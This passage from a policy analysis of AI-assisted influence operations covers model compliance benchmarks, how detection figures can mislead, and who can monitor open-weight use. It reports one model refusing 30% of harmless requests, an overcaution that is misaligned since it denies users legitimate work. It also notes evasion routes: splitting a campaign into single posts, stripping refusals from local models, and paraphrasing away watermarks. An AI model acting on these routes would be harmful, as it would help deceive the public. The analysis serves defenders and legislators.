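| Anthropic, three Claude models | No | 9.0–13.2% | 70–72% |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Yes | 25.3% | 88% |
| OpenAI, three GPT-5.6 models | No | 44.5–53.6% | 95–97% |
| DeepSeek, two V4 models | Yes | 61.7–66.6% | 96% |
| Google, two Gemini models | No | 63.8–65.7% | 98–100% |
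| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66.5% | 91% |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.2 | Yes | 75.6% | 99% |
| Google, Gemma 4 | Yes | 78.3% | 97% |
| Mistral, three Ministral models | Yes | 87.9–90.7% | 95–97% |

A simple average of Quelle and colleagues' figures is 39% for the eight closed models and 71% for the nine from open-weight families. This is a rough comparison that the paper itself doesn't make. Without Mistral's three small models, the open average falls to 62%, slightly below both Gemini models. The developer seems to matter more than whether the weights are public.

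Mistral's models often made the claims worse, adding invented details or consequences in more than 60% of their responses. The GPT-5.6 models almost never did this. One Mistral model rewrote a claim as an accusation about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons", which wasn't in the original.

A low score can also come from excessive caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 9% of the state-linked claims but also only 70% of harmless ones, such as the fact that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had a different bias, complying with 96% of the harmless claims but only 18% of well-documented claims critical of China.

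The benchmark is weak evidence of what a model would do on an operator's own machine, because the researchers reached all 17 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies running them. Moonshot's filter, for instance, blocked 55 of 200 requests about China before Kimi K3 could answer. Someone with a downloaded copy wouldn't face that filter and could also alter the model so that it stops refusing. For operators who host a model themselves, how easily its refusals can be removed matters more than how often it refuses.

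The tests were also only in English, and they measured whether models would write a post, not whether it would persuade anyone. Each request was for a single post. GPT-5.6 models complied with about half of these requests, whereas ChatGPT refused outright to help with the plan against Takaichi. The model versions differ, but an operator will probably get further by asking for one post at a time than by describing the whole campaign.

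### How reports can fall while misuse grows

If more operators run their own models, the number of published cases could fall while the number of operations rises. If providers publish every case they find, the relationship is

Reported operations = total operations × share touching a monitored provider × detection rate

The numbers below are illustrative. In the first row, 100 operations exist, 80 of them use a monitored provider at some stage, and the providers find half of those, so they report 40. In the second row, the number of operations has doubled to 200, but only 30%, or 60, use a monitored provider. The providers still find half of those, so they report only 30.

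| Illustrative case | Total operations | Share touching a monitored provider | Detection rate | Reported | Not found by providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| Operators move to their own machines | 200 | 30% | 50% | 30 | 170 |
| Strict duties, few operators leave | 100 | 70% | 80% | 56 | 44 |
| Strict duties, many operators leave | 100 | 40% | 80% | 32 | 68 |

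The number of operations that providers didn't find would have almost tripled, even though the fall in the count from 40 to 30 might lead a newspaper reader to think the problem had shrunk by a quarter. The two-list estimate described earlier wouldn't show this increase, because it covers only operations that used the provider's models.

An operation can become harder to find even if it still uses a monitored service for some tasks. The Takaichi campaign used ChatGPT only for a failed request and some editing. If many operators drafted locally and used a commercial model only for paperwork, the share of operations using a monitored service would stay high, but providers would probably detect a smaller proportion of them because investigators would have fewer requests to work from.

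### Why operators still use monitored services

Operators continue to use commercial models despite two and a half years of bans and public reports. OpenAI was still finding Russian and Iranian operations on ChatGPT in October 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that influence operators used AI for research, writing, translation and coding, and that people from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using it to produce political satire and other propaganda. Google had not found this output in public and saw no breakthrough in what the operators could do.

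This evidence is biased because companies can describe only operators who use their services. An operator who moved to a private server in 2024 and made no mistakes won't appear in any of these reports. But the evidence still shows that many operators accept the risk of detection even though free alternatives exist.

Convenience is probably a large part of the reason. A chatbot subscription works in any browser and in dozens of languages, and the provider maintains the software. A small Llama model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, which a good gaming computer can provide. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several expensive chips and someone to maintain it, which a police force can manage more easily than a man in rural Bangladesh.

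Operators also have a reason to stay with commercial providers because commercial agent tools can write code, search the web and handle files with little setup. Price matters less to a well-funded operation. In a separate Russian case from February 2026, OpenAI found proposals for influence work in Africa with an annual budget of up to $600,000, which a few subscriptions would hardly have affected.

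Some hackers work hard to keep using the best commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes hackers who register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and use relay software that combines several accounts into one connection. In one hacking case that Anthropic reported, the attackers used a customer's stolen API key for about three weeks. Influence operators could use the same methods, and a provider would then see their requests mixed with other people's.

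Strict duties would therefore drive some operators away, but probably not all of them. In the table's examples, 80 of the 100 operations use a monitored provider at the start. If the duties raised the detection rate from 50% to 80%, providers would find fewer operations than before only if more than 30 of those 80 left.

Whether operators leave for open-weight models also depends on the type of duty. Identity checks for everyone would give careful operators a strong reason to leave immediately. A duty to publish confirmed cases would add less pressure, because operators already risk a ban and a public report at OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also make operators less likely to move to smaller providers. Operators who leave may have to accept worse tools and do their own maintenance, which is a modest benefit for everyone else. The possibility that some might leave isn't a good reason to abandon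 reasonable detection, but it means legislators shouldn't treat a fall in reports as evidence that detection worked.

### Who can still act

Several kinds of company can still see part of an operation that uses open-weight models.

| Who | What they see | What legislators or others could ask | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference hosts | Accounts, payments and usually prompts | The same duties as other providers | Operators can use their own machines or a host abroad |
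| Model repositories | Uploads, descriptions and download counts | Records of uploaders and action against models made for deception | Copies remain in circulation |
| Cloud companies | The customer and the computers they rent | Checks on large customers and action on tips | Small models don't need rented computers |
| Distribution platforms | Accounts, timing, networks and audiences | Removal, published indicators and data for researchers | Operators can use their own sites or real influencers |
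| Researchers | Public posts, websites and leaks | Investigations, archives and tips | They depend heavily on operators' mistakes |

Inference hosts should come first, because people can use an open-weight model without running it on their own hardware. Joyce's *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* describes malware used by Russian state-backed hackers that sent its requests to Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and also offers access to models that are already running. That was a hacking case, but an influence operator who used the same kind of service would leave an account and a record of requests.

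The draft duty already covers large hosts and requires smaller ones to act on credible tips. When requests come through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, however, the host may not be able to tell which customer sent them. The intermediary could attach a stable, anonymous customer number to each request. The host could then see that one customer had asked for 500 comments and ask the intermediary to investigate.

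Hugging Face and other repositories can see that someone has uploaded an uncensored model and how often people download it, but not what anyone does with it afterwards. Removing all uncensored models would be excessive, because novelists and safety researchers also use them, and it wouldn't affect the copy on Dougan's server. A repository could reasonably remove a model that its maker advertises for running fake accounts, and keep records of who uploaded it.

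Cloud companies that rent out powerful chips could verify large customers, which might expose a marketing firm that runs a big model for several clients. Verification wouldn't affect a GRU-funded server in Moscow. Web hosts may be more useful. Recorded Future traced CopyCop's 35 American sites to a single address owned by Akamai, an American company, which could have taken them all offline after one well-supported complaint. CopyCop prepares for takedowns by keeping copies of some sites under other domains, so a host would have to act more than once.

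Distribution platforms matter most for detection because an operation has to appear in public to influence anyone, whichever model wrote the text. The accounts that spread the Takaichi memes were new, posted the same images and had almost no followers, which are also weaknesses of accounts whose operators write posts by hand. Governments that want to detect operations that use open-weight models should therefore put at least as much effort into platforms' reporting and researchers' access to data as into rules for AI developers.

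### Licences, watermarks and the AI Act

Developers of open-weight models can attach conditions to their licences, but they can rarely enforce them against an operator. Meta's terms for Llama 3 prohibit using the model to create or promote disinformation, so CopyCop almost certainly breaks them, but Meta would gain nothing by suing the GRU. DeepSeek-R1's licence has no such condition. Licence terms are more useful against companies, such as advertising agencies or inference hosts, that have customers and assets in a country with working courts.

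Watermarks are hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words) into two equal groups each time the model chooses one, and the software slightly favours one group. Ordinary text should contain about half favoured words. If a text has T words, of which g are favoured, a detector calculates how far it is from that expectation:

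z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

Suppose 70% of the words are favoured. In a 200-word article, z is then about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts. In a 30-word comment, z is only about 2.2, and about one in 50 unmarked comments would look at least as suspicious. A platform that checked millions of comments this way would wrongly accuse a huge number of people.

Whoever runs an open-weight model can usually switch its watermark off. Researchers have tried to train the watermark into the model, but further training can weaken it, and an operator can paraphrase or translate the text with another model. A watermark would help a provider confirm that its own service generated an article on a fake news site, but the lack of one wouldn't show that a person wrote the article.

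The EU's AI Act requires providers of text-generating systems, including open-source ones, to mark the output in a machine-readable way, but Dougan is unlikely to comply.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some other duties, mainly writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", so a large open-weight model has the same duty to report serious incidents as a closed one. But the models in the documented cases are probably too small to fall in this category. A standard estimate of training compute is six times a model's active parameters times the number of training tokens. That gives about 7 × 10^23 operations for the small Llama 3 model, 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1's base model and 8 × 10^24 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, all below the Act's threshold of 10^25.

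Lowering the threshold would bring these models under the incident-reporting duty, but their developers still wouldn't know who uses them. Meta, for example, can't report an incident on a server it can't monitor. Removing the exemption would also burden universities and small companies that publish models, while an operator could keep using a copy downloaded years ago. A duty to monitor use makes more sense for inference hosts, which can usually see what their customers ask for.
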